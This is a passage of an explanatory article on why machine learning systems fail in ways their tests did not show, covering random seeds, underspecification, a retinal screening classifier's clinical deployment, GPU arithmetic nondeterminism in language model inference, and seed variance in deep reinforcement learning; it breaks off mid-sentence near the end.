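# Why machine learning systems fail in ways their tests did not show: random seeds, training data and curated test sets

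## How a model is trained, tested and put to use

Machine learning is a way of making software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer writes. The product is a model, a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis. Developers fit the model to one set of examples, score it on others they kept back, and then build it into something people use. A model can score well and still fail in use because of chance during training, defects in the data, tests too narrow to expose a problem, or differences between where developers tested it and where people use it.

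### Training and the random seed

Most current models are neural networks, functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes how one such network learns to detect diabetic eye disease. Its parameters start at random values. The network computes a grade for one photograph, and the training program compares that grade with the one doctors gave. The program then changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error on that photograph. It goes through the whole training set in this way many times.

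In symbols, write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x with parameters θ, and ℓ for a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct answer y. Training is a search for a θ that makes the average loss over the n training examples small:

L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

Gulshan and colleagues' network had 22 million parameters, too many to try every setting. The search instead begins at one setting and changes it in small steps to reduce the loss. Many settings give nearly the same average loss, and the one the search reaches depends on the starting point and the order of the examples.

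A training program uses a random number generator to choose the model's starting values and the order of the training data. The random seed is the number that starts the generator. Changing the seed changes both choices, even when the data and code stay the same. A run is one complete training from a given recipe with one seed. A developer who trains once reports the score of one run out of the very many that the same recipe could have produced.

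### The held-out test

A close fit to the training examples is weak evidence that a model will work on new ones, because a network with millions of parameters can partly memorise the examples it was trained on. Developers therefore set some examples aside and score the model on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which the field depends. When many groups compete on the same public test set, it becomes a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how benchmarks grew from an aid to funding decisions into the dominant way of judging models. It gives the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers regard as solved, with methods now reaching about 99.87% accuracy.

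A held-out test rests on the assumption that future inputs will come from the same source as the test examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) states this formally. If the training data come from a distribution P, the average loss on a randomly chosen held-out set estimates the expected loss on a new example drawn from P. A good result then supports a guarantee about the model's aggregate performance on future data from P.

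That guarantee covers only an average over P. A fault in a small group of inputs hardly changes the average. If one photograph in a hundred comes from a certain camera, and the model gets half of those wrong instead of none, overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point. The held-out score gives no information about how the model handles a camera that contributed no photographs.

### Reinforcement learning

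Reinforcement learning uses trial and error for tasks that have no list of correct answers to fit. A robot learning to walk can detect that it fell, but no table gives it the right joint movement for every moment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent, which chooses actions, interacting with an environment, which is everything the agent acts on. At each step the agent receives information about the state of the environment and picks an action according to its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step. A complete sequence of steps is an episode. In the robot example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an episode ends when the robot reaches its goal or falls. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the total reward from a given step onward. Later rewards usually count for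 less, so the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. Unlike the eye classifier, which learns from photographs collected beforehand, a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data, since its actions decide which situations it meets next.

### An eye classifier, from data collection to clinic

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Gulshan and colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted software that could determine from a photograph of the retina whether the patient should see a specialist. They collected 128,175 photographs from EyePACS, a screening network in the United States, and from three eye hospitals in India. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each photograph three to seven times.

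The "correct answers" used to train and test the network are majority opinions, and graders disagree. In the first of two test sets, eight ophthalmologists graded every photograph. Among photographs that the majority judged to show disease serious enough for referral, average agreement was 77.7%, and the panel was unanimous on only 19.6%. The team accepts that the network may do worse on subtle signs that most graders would miss. The team also deliberately included extra photographs of diseased eyes, so 28.1% of the development photographs showed referable disease, compared with 7.8% in the first test set.

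Training introduces chance into a model. The team started with some random parameter values but took the others from a network that had already learned to classify everyday objects, which sped up training and improved the result. It used 80% of the development photographs to fit the parameters and 20% to settle choices such as when to stop training. It then trained ten networks on the same data and averaged their predictions, a common way to reduce the effect of differences between runs.

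D'Amour and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that were identical except for the random starting values in the last stage of training. They scored the models on the standard test set and then on a stress test, which uses inputs chosen to probe something the held-out test does not check. In this case, the inputs were photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The ten models' scores varied more on these photographs than on the standard set. The stress test had only 287 photographs, against 3,712 in the standard set, and scores on small sets vary more by chance, but they tested for this and found sample size an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). They call the underlying condition underspecification, meaning that the same training procedure can produce many models with equal held-out scores that behave differently on other inputs.

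A classifier of this kind returns a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a patient is referred. That choice affects both sensitivity, the share of diseased cases the system catches, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it does not flag. At a high threshold, Gulshan and colleagues' system caught 617 of the 683 referable cases in the first test set and raised 150 false alarms among the 8,105 others, for a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1%. A lower threshold, better suited to screening, gave a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4%.

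On the second test set, Messidor-2, from three French hospitals, sensitivity at the strict threshold was 87.0% (95% confidence interval 81.1% to 91.0%). The interval is wide because the set contains only 254 referable cases. It reflects chance in which photographs ended up in the test, but not chance in training, because the team tested a single averaged system.

All of these scores also exclude photographs that doctors considered too poor to grade, which were 1,158 of 9,946 in the first set and three of 1,748 in Messidor-2. When Gulshan and colleagues instead counted an ungradable photograph as a reason for referral, specificity at the looser threshold fell from 93.4% to 84.0%. With the same network and threshold, false alarms rose from roughly 7 to 16 in every hundred photographs that called for no referral.

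The next stage is use in the clinic. *A generalizability analysis framework for bias resilience* describes the intended workflow, in which staff take the photograph with whatever camera they have, the software returns a referral decision within seconds, and an alert appears in the patient's electronic record. A test on stored photographs leaves out several of these steps. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use Google's system in eleven clinics in Thailand and found that the clinics had trouble supplying images of the quality it required. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and patients with a rejected image had to see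 a specialist elsewhere on another day. Slow internet connections delayed the other patients. In response, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel, as Beede (2020) describes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

Slow connections can also affect accuracy, because they give clinics a reason to compress their files. *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems* measured the effect of compression on a classifier of this kind. When files shrank below 250 kilobytes, the classifier's score for ranking diseased eyes above healthy ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) dropped from 0.936 to 0.900.

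The system's diagnoses remained mostly accurate when it moved from the laboratory to the clinic. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For disease that threatened sight, the system reached a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Retina specialists reading the same images reached 84.8% and 95.5%. In India, where Google's system had screened more than 600,000 people, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 photographs and found a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease. These figures somewhat overstate the system's accuracy, because the sample kept only photographs on which three graders could reach consensus, and the accuracy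 calculation again excluded the ungradable ones. The system called 20.9% of the photographs ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the doctors. The headline scores from 2016 did not measure the share of patients who got a diagnosis from the system at all.

### The complaint of Lavin and colleagues

In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), researchers and engineers from universities, NASA and several companies, propose a staged review process borrowed from spaceflight. They begin by complaining that developers build models in testbeds cut off from the real world and from the larger systems the models will join. Developers typically train and test on "only a handful of curated datasets", they write, with little thought for later users. Developers also put models into software without regard for the randomness in them. The paper's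 example is the "massive effect" of random seeds in deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network.

The paragraph reads as common knowledge and gives little evidence. The only source for the remark about seeds is *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, which Henderson and colleagues published in 2018, according to the reference list of the 2022 journal version by Lavin and colleagues. The remarks about curated datasets and testbeds have no citation. It therefore makes sense to split the complaint into claims that evidence could support or undermine.

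- **Seeds matter.** If a team repeats a recipe with nothing changed except the seed, the results should differ by enough to alter what a reader would conclude. Henderson and colleagues' evidence concerns reinforcement learning, and whether it extends to classifiers or language models needs evidence of its own. D'Amour and colleagues' ten eye classifiers suggest that the answer can depend on the test as well as on the model.
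- **Curated tests mislead.** Here the evidence would be high scores on a few fixed datasets alongside poor behaviour on the inputs that users actually bring. A held-out score that holds for data from the same source has not misled anyone about that source. The trouble starts when people read it as a statement about other hospitals, cameras or patients.
- **Testbed results do not carry over.** Lavin and colleagues use "testbed" for simulated environments or data built to resemble real conditions, and in the journal version they write that a gap between simulation and the real world is nearly always there. The word also fits any simplified setting in which developers try a model out, including a folder of good photographs. The eye classifier shows why the claim has to name a quantity: accuracy on gradable images carried over fairly well, and the share of usable images was a problem in both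 countries.

The last two claims overlap, but one can be true without the other. A test set gives misleading results when it contains the wrong inputs. Operation, meaning use in the real setting, adds people, other software, networks and procedures, which can cause trouble even when every input is familiar. For example, patients at a Thai clinic with a slow connection would still have had to wait if the classifier had been perfect.

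By the same distinction, a model inherits a fault when something present in its training causes the fault in use. If the graders regularly overlooked faint lesions, a network trained on their grades will tend to overlook them in the clinic too. The slow connection played no part in training, so it is not an inherited fault.

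## Where chance enters training and use

A random seed fixes a network's starting values and the order of its training examples, but it does not control every source of chance. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the main sources for ordinary networks. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) adds those specific to reinforcement learning. The table below combines the two lists and adds the random sampling of a language model's answers, which matters once people use the model.

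| Source | What changes | Does a seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights (the network's starting parameters) | Where the search for good parameters begins | Yes |
| Order of examples | Which examples drive each update, and in what sequence | Yes |
| Augmentation | Random crops and mirror images of the training pictures | Yes |
| Dropout | Which internal units the program switches off at each step | Yes |
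| Environment | What follows an action | In a simulator, usually |
| Exploration | Which random actions the agent tries | Yes |
| Hardware arithmetic | The last digits of long sums | No |
| Sampling of answers | Which word a language model produces next | Only the random draw itself |

Even a "yes" in the last column depends on the programmer, because a training program may contain several random number generators and the seed controls only those that receive it. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process both pictures and text, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not data shuffling, so all three runs in each group used the same order of examples. The paper discloses this and treats its reported spread as a lower bound.

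### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. In the default format of most programming languages, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Computers round the result of each floating-point addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240. A short program in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Their true sum is zero, but the program gets 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

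Neural networks compute very long sums, usually on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of operations at once. To add a long list, a GPU can split it into blocks, add up the blocks in parallel and combine the subtotals. How it splits the list depends on the chip model and how much work arrives together. Some routines add the subtotals in whatever order the cores finish, so the same chip can give different answers to the same sum.

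Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one operation of this kind in cuDNN, a widely used library of neural network routines. A developer can switch the behaviour off, which reduces speed by about 15%, but cannot control it by setting a seed.

Rounding is coarser in the 16-bit formats that language models often use. In one of them, BF16, the number 1.00012 becomes 1.0. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders and get different totals in BF16 but the same total in FP32, a 32-bit format.

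### How training amplifies small differences

Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories. They then trained it again, keeping every source of chance fixed but changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 points after two passes, and 10.42 points after three.

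By the end of training, the accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but the models still differed. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the one-bit change in 100 runs, pairs of the resulting models disagreed on an average of 10.6% of the test pictures. When they let every source of chance vary, the average was 10.7%.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has a single parameter θ, and each training step moves it against the slope g of the loss, with step size η:

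θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · g(θₜ)

If two runs differ by a small amount δ, then after one step they differ by about

δₜ₊₁ ≈ (1 − ηh) · δₜ

where h is the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its slope changes. In a gentle bowl, with ηh between 0 and 2, the gap shrinks. Where the surface bends downward (h below 0) or curves so sharply that the step overshoots (ηh above 2), the gap grows. A linear model trained with a standard loss has a surface with no downward bends, and its runs should stay together if the steps are small enough. They did: after one-bit changes, Summers and Dinneen's linear models gave identical predictions on the whole test set. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to bring the spread back.

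Disturbing a network early in training affects the result much more than disturbing it later. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, disturbed the copy's weights and finished training both with identical random choices. They measured the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of parameters. A rise in loss along this line, which they call a barrier, means that the networks ended in different valleys of the loss surface. Changing a single weight at the start reliably produced a barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect after just 0.5% of training, and after half of training only very large ones, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, had any. The effect of a disturbance did not grow exponentially, although the simplified calculation suggests it would if h stayed constant. Kwok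 and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

Summers and Dinneen kept training runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let the random choices differ. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as if the runs had differed from the start. This is compatible with the result from Kwok and colleagues, who nudged the network only once, whereas Summers and Dinneen changed the random choices at every later step. Networks in the same valley can also behave differently on individual examples. Controlling chance only in the early, sensitive phase of training is therefore unlikely to make runs agree.

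Starting from a pretrained network usually makes further training more stable, but longer pretraining does not always help. Kwok and colleagues took versions of the language model BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps and trained each further on several language tasks. On two of the tasks, the version pretrained the longest was the most sensitive to small changes.

### How much each source contributes

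To measure the effect of one source of randomness, a researcher varies it and holds the others fixed. Summers and Dinneen did this with 100 runs per source. Kim, Kotha and colleagues did it in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) for language models with 300 million parameters, training five models per condition on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). *The FID Lottery* (2026) covers image generators and includes one extra source, the random noise that training adds at every step. It scores models by FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones.

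| What varied | Summers and Dinneen: accuracy, points | Kim and colleagues: loss | *The FID Lottery*: FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 0.0076 | 0.294 |
| Order of examples | 0.25 | 0.0072 | 0.221 |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | – | – |
| Noise added in training | – | – | 0.336 |
| Hardware arithmetic | 0.22 | – | – |
| All of the above that apply | 0.26 | 0.0082 | 0.438 |

Each entry is the standard deviation across runs. The columns use different units, so entries can be compared only within a column. Kim and colleagues' three figures are too close to rank, because a standard deviation estimated from five models is uncertain by roughly a third.

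Hardware arithmetic, which nobody chose, mattered about as much in the image classifier as replacing all the initial weights. The sources also do not add up. If they acted separately, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) would add, and Summers and Dinneen's classifier would show a combined spread of

√(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.47 points

The measured value was 0.26. The same sum for the image generators gives 0.50, but the measured value was 0.438. Amplification explains the shortfall. Once one disturbance has sent a run towards one of the recipe's many possible end points, a second disturbance mostly swaps that end point for another. Fixing a single source therefore removes little of the variation, so the spread in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* may not be far too small despite its unintended fixed order. In the table, varying the initial weights alone gives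 88% of the full spread for the classifier and 67% for the image generators.

Larger language models vary in the same way. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens varied greatly in benchmark accuracy when only the initial weights changed. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined which kinds of text contribute most at each stage of training. The broad pattern was the same across ordinary seeds, but it may depend somewhat more on the order of the data than on the initial weights.

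In reinforcement learning, the sources of chance seem to differ more in their effects. Nagarajan and colleagues trained agents to play the video game Breakout, five for each source of chance. The standard deviation of final scores was 12.4% of the mean when only GPU arithmetic varied, and 43.6% when only the initial weights varied. With so few agents, that difference is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level.

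*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) tested whether some initial weights are simply better than others for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a narrower task. If so, a developer could find a good set and keep it. The study took the initial weights and data orders of ten seeds and trained all ninety new pairings from scratch. A seed's original score barely correlated with how its weights did with other data orders (−0.12) or how its data order did with other weights (0.02). Performance seemed to depend on the combination of weights and order, but each pairing was trained only once, so some of the apparent interaction could be the variation that any retraining brings.

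The training recipe also determines how long the initial weights matter. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the overall size of the initial weights in a CIFAR-10 classifier and averaged over ten seeds at each size. With a plain training method and a low learning rate (small steps), test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the initial size, although every version fitted more than 99.5% of its training examples. With a well-tuned standard recipe, the difference disappeared and accuracy was 94.2%. This result concerns only the overall size of the initial weights and does not show that different seeds lead to the same model.

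### Different answers at temperature zero

A trained language model no longer changes, yet it can still answer the same question differently. At each step the model computes a score zᵢ for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The model then draws a token at random. The temperature T controls how much probability goes to lower-scoring tokens. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one, so a setting of zero means always choosing that token. With no random draw, the same prompt should give the same answer.

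Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The same prompt can produce different answers because a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The batch size varies with the number of people using the service, and it affects how the GPU splits its sums. Thinking Machines Lab found that the variation is not caused by GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. The operations that produce an answer do not normally depend on which core finishes first, and repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

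A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two runs chose different words. Once one token differs, the model predicts every later token from a different text.

Near-ties between the top two tokens are rare at any one position but likely somewhere in a long answer. If each token has a probability p of flipping, an answer of L tokens changes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured the gaps between the top two tokens and the size of the rounding shifts between types of GPU. Its figures imply a p of very roughly 0.003 in BF16. At that rate, 59% of 300-token answers and 95% of 1,000-token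 answers would change. In its tests of three models on four benchmarks, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. On a single type of GPU, changing only the batch altered up to 25% of answers.

Different wording can change a score, though it need not. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve combinations, or about three of the test's 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, its standard deviation was 1.04 points.

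Making the answers identical slows generation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that each sum is done in the same order at any batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The rewritten version took 55 seconds, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into SGLang, a program for serving language models.

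That fix works within one type of GPU. To get agreement across types, Yuan and colleagues do the calculations in 32-bit precision, which makes flips rare. Cooper and colleagues also fix the order of addition in the operations that make up most of the computation. Their version ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than Yuan and colleagues' version, and one problem still differed across all their tests combined.

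Some unexplained differences come from changes in the input rather than from arithmetic. One of the models Cooper and colleagues tested has a template that inserts the current date into the prompt. When a test ran past midnight, the prompt changed, and the share of problems with differing answers rose by as much as 37.6 percentage points. The increase looked like hardware noise until they held the date constant.

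### Repeatable, reproducible and robust

People often confuse repeatability, reproducibility and robustness, which need different evidence. A result is repeatable if running the same program with the same seed gives exactly the same result (Nagarajan and colleagues call this replicability). A conclusion is reproducible if it still holds with new seeds. A model is robust if small changes in its input don't change its behaviour.

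A drone simulation shows that fixing the random seed does not remove all chance. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) connects reinforcement learning programs to Gazebo, a standard robot simulator. The usual connection passes messages through separate software, ROS 2, whose delays vary, so an action can take effect several simulation steps late. GzDRL removes that source of chance by applying each action at the next step.

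Haridevan and colleagues trained a simulated drone to hover. Five runs with one seed produced identical parameters at every saved stage and a final return of 18.43 ± 0.00. Five runs with different seeds gave 18.08 ± 1.27. The five same-seed runs contain no more information about the training recipe than a single run does, although the ± 0.00 would look like great precision in a results table. Reproducibility also depends on the specific conclusion. The conclusion that this recipe reaches a return above 10 would probably hold with new seeds, but the conclusion that it beats a rival by half a point might not.

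Repeatability is still useful because a developer can rerun a strange result and examine it. However, when Nagarajan and colleagues ran the same deterministic program on two machines with different GPUs and software versions, the learning curves differed. Reusing a seed also doesn't isolate the effect of a change to the training recipe. Any such change also disturbs the run, and the one-bit experiment shows that even a meaningless disturbance can alter the final model as much as a new seed does.

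The hover experiment did not test robustness, because every evaluation used the same 20 episodes. A model can be repeatable and still fragile. For example, an eye classifier may give the same photograph the same grade every time, but a different grade once a clinic compresses the file. Likewise, the Feynman fix guarantees the same answer to the same prompt, but a user who rewords the question may still get a different answer.

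## Why deep reinforcement learning varies so much between seeds

The remark by Lavin and colleagues about the "massive effect" of random seeds goes back to an experiment by Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), reported in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*. They trained agents to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane and is rewarded for running fast. They used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They trained ten agents that differed only in the seed, split them at random into two groups of five, and averaged the learning curves (return plotted against training time) within each group. The two averages differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), and a reader could easily have mistaken them for the results of two different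 algorithms. On a second robot, Hopper, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.18).

Here t is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large between groups that do not really differ. Islam and colleagues averaged both figures over the whole learning curve, so t and p do not describe a single comparison. All ten runs also came from one recipe, so there was no real difference to find. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two fives, and the split that puts the five lowest scores against the five highest looks significant however close the runs lie. If the scores were the whole numbers from 1 to 10, that split would give t = −5 and p = 0.001, and dividing every score by a thousand would change neither number. The experiment shows that averages of five runs can mislead, but it does not measure how often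 they do or how far apart single runs lie.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018), which Lavin and colleagues cite, reports the HalfCheetah split again with the same t and p values. This is not an independent replication, because the two papers share authors and use the same code for this test.

Henderson and colleagues' wider comparison gives a better idea of the size of the effect. It covers four algorithms: TRPO; Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits large policy changes more simply than TRPO does; ACKTR, which also limits the size of updates; and Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which can learn from old experience as well as new. (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) omits ACKTR from its list and includes two algorithms that were not in the experiment.) Henderson and colleagues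 trained each algorithm with five seeds on each of four simulated robots. The table gives the average return with 95% confidence bounds, calculated by resampling the five results 10,000 times.

| Robot | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664–6,574) | 3,889 (2,288–5,132) | 1,255 (1,000–1,465) | 3,043 (1,920–4,166) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (608–2,370) | 2,547 (1,876–3,218) | 2,965 (2,855–3,076) | 2,716 (2,589–2,848) |
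| Walker2d | 1,582 (902–2,175) | 2,285 (1,246–3,236) | 3,073 (2,958–3,183) | 2,927 (2,515–3,361) |
| Swimmer | 32 (22–46) | 50 (42–55) | 215 (142–288) | 108 (101–119) |

The effect of the seed depends heavily on the algorithm and the task. On Hopper, the interval for DDPG is eight times as wide as for TRPO. On Walker2d, ACKTR scored 44% higher than DDPG on average, but the interval for that difference runs from 81% lower to 112% higher. Single runs vary more than these intervals suggest, because the intervals are for averages of five runs.

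### How early luck shapes later data

A supervised model meets the same training examples, with the same answers, in every run. An agent learns from episodes it collects itself, and each round of training changes the policy that will collect the next ones:

Dₖ ~ p(D | θₖ), then θₖ₊₁ = update(θₖ, Dₖ)

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy being trained produces the episodes it learns from. A chance difference in the first batch of episodes changes the policy's parameters, which changes the kind of episode in the next batch. Supervised learning lacks this feedback loop because the distribution of the data does not depend on the model's parameters.

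A small example shows how early chance can determine what an agent learns. Suppose an agent can choose between two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 1. Lever B gives 0 or 3 with equal probability, so its average reward is 1.5. The agent tries each lever once, then keeps using the one that gave more. In half of all runs, B gives 0 on the first try and the agent settles on A. In the other half, it settles on B. The average rewards from these runs therefore form two clusters, one at 1 and one at 1.5. A supervised model trained on a long record of both levers would learn that B is better in almost every run. Real agents continue to explore, but they usually explore less as training proceeds.

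*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) offers a theory of why seeds matter so much. A policy that happens to find good examples early improves quickly and finds more of them, while one that finds none in time can end up learning nothing. In one example, a simulated arm was supposed to move its tip to a target. Its initial weights produced very large forces, so the arm began to spin, and from then on almost everything it experienced was spinning. To get out of that state, it needed to take several well-chosen exploratory actions in a row, and it never took them. In another run, a HalfCheetah learned to travel on its back. Irpan guesses that it first found that falling forward was better than standing still, then that a hard push added a flip. After that, it was easier to get better at moving upside down than to learn to run.

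The loop has a second part in algorithms that learn a value function, an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that will follow from taking action a in state s. No one can supply the correct value, so the program builds a target from the reward r it observed and its own estimate for the next state s′ and action a′:

target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Early in training, Q(s′, a′) is close to a random number. Suppose an action earns 1 and leads to a state that is really worth 9. With γ = 0.99, the correct value of the action is about 9.9. If the network instead values the next state at 20, the target becomes 20.8, and training pushes the estimate towards that. The policy learns from these estimates, so the error affects which actions the agent tries. If an estimate is too high, the agent tries the action and can correct the estimate from the results, but if it is too low, the agent avoids the action and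 may never correct it. Designers reduce the problem by computing the target with a slowly changing copy of the network, or by training two networks and using the lower estimate, but the targets still change during training and differ between runs.

When rewards are rare, early training depends more on chance. If an untrained policy reaches any reward in one episode out of 500, the chance that it finds none in 1,000 episodes is (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. Runs that find no reward have nothing to learn from, and the others begin learning at very different times. Irpan cites a published experiment on a version of HalfCheetah with sparser rewards, in which about a quarter of the TRPO runs ended with near-zero reward.

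Differences between seeds can stay hidden when agents train in pairs. Irpan describes an experiment by Lanctot and colleagues in which pairs of agents learned laser tag by playing against each other, with five seeds. Paired players learned to approach and shoot each other. When players from different runs met, that behaviour broke down, because each had learned only about its training opponent.

### Testing the explanation

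If early luck matters so much, two runs that share their starting weights and first experience should end up alike. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) tested this in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, using a DDPG-type agent that controls simulated bodies from camera images. They chose five tasks with unusually large variation and first ran 40 seeds on each. On one of them, a walking task, several runs had learned nothing after 500 episodes, and most of these still had learned nothing after 1,000. The other runs performed fairly similarly.

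They then trained pairs of agents. The two agents in each pair had the same initial weights and the same first batch of random actions, but all later random choices differed. Across ten pairs, the two agents' scores barely correlated on any of the tasks. A correlation from ten pairs is imprecise, but a strong effect of the starting point should have appeared. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which some agents do better because they start with good weights or have a lucky first few minutes. It doesn't count against the loop itself, because the paired agents gathered different data after the first batch.

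Bjorck and colleagues also tested whether the tasks were so delicate that only a lucky policy could earn any reward. They replaced a growing share of trained policies' actions with random ones. Returns fell gradually, which suggests that approximate solutions also earn reward. Starting with an image-processing network that had already learned useful features reduced the average standard deviation of returns only slightly, from 181 to 174 on tasks with a maximum return of 1,000.

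In the failed walking runs, the more specific fault was that the network's raw outputs were too large for training to correct. The agent's actions must lie between −1 and 1, so the network passes each raw output z through the function tanh, which flattens out towards those limits. Training changes the policy in proportion to the slope of that function, 1 − tanh²(z), which is 0.79 at z = 0.5 but only 0.0002 at z = 5. A network with large raw outputs therefore pushes every joint to its limit, and training barely changes it. All the runs seemed to start in this condition. Most got out of it, but the failed ones stayed in it throughout training. Irpan's spinning arm, which applied extreme forces, seems to have had the same problem.

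The network's design put every run at risk of failing, and chance determined which ones did not. The walking result supports the idea that early failure makes further failure more likely, but it also shows that bad exploration need not be the cause. The program added random exploration after the tanh step, so these agents tried other actions but could hardly learn from the results.

### The spread across 59 tasks

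The 2017 experiments had five or ten runs per condition, too few to show how the results were distributed. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran 100 seeds per algorithm on each of 59 simulated control tasks. They tested PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a later algorithm that also rewards the agent for varying its actions, and scored each run by its average return over all of training.

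The scores often did not follow a bell curve. A standard test of normality found significant departures in about 68% of the distributions. Some distributions had a long tail of poor runs, and some had two separate peaks. On pendulum-swingup, a task where the agent must swing a hanging pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed.

A results table that gives only an average and a standard deviation can hide such failures. Suppose 30% of runs score 0 and the other 70% score 100. The average is 70 and the standard deviation is 100 · √(0.3 · 0.7) ≈ 46, so "70 ± 46" covers the range from 24 to 116. That range contains no failed run, and it extends past the best possible score. Tanaka and Mahmood found the same problem in their pendulum results. They recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible range:

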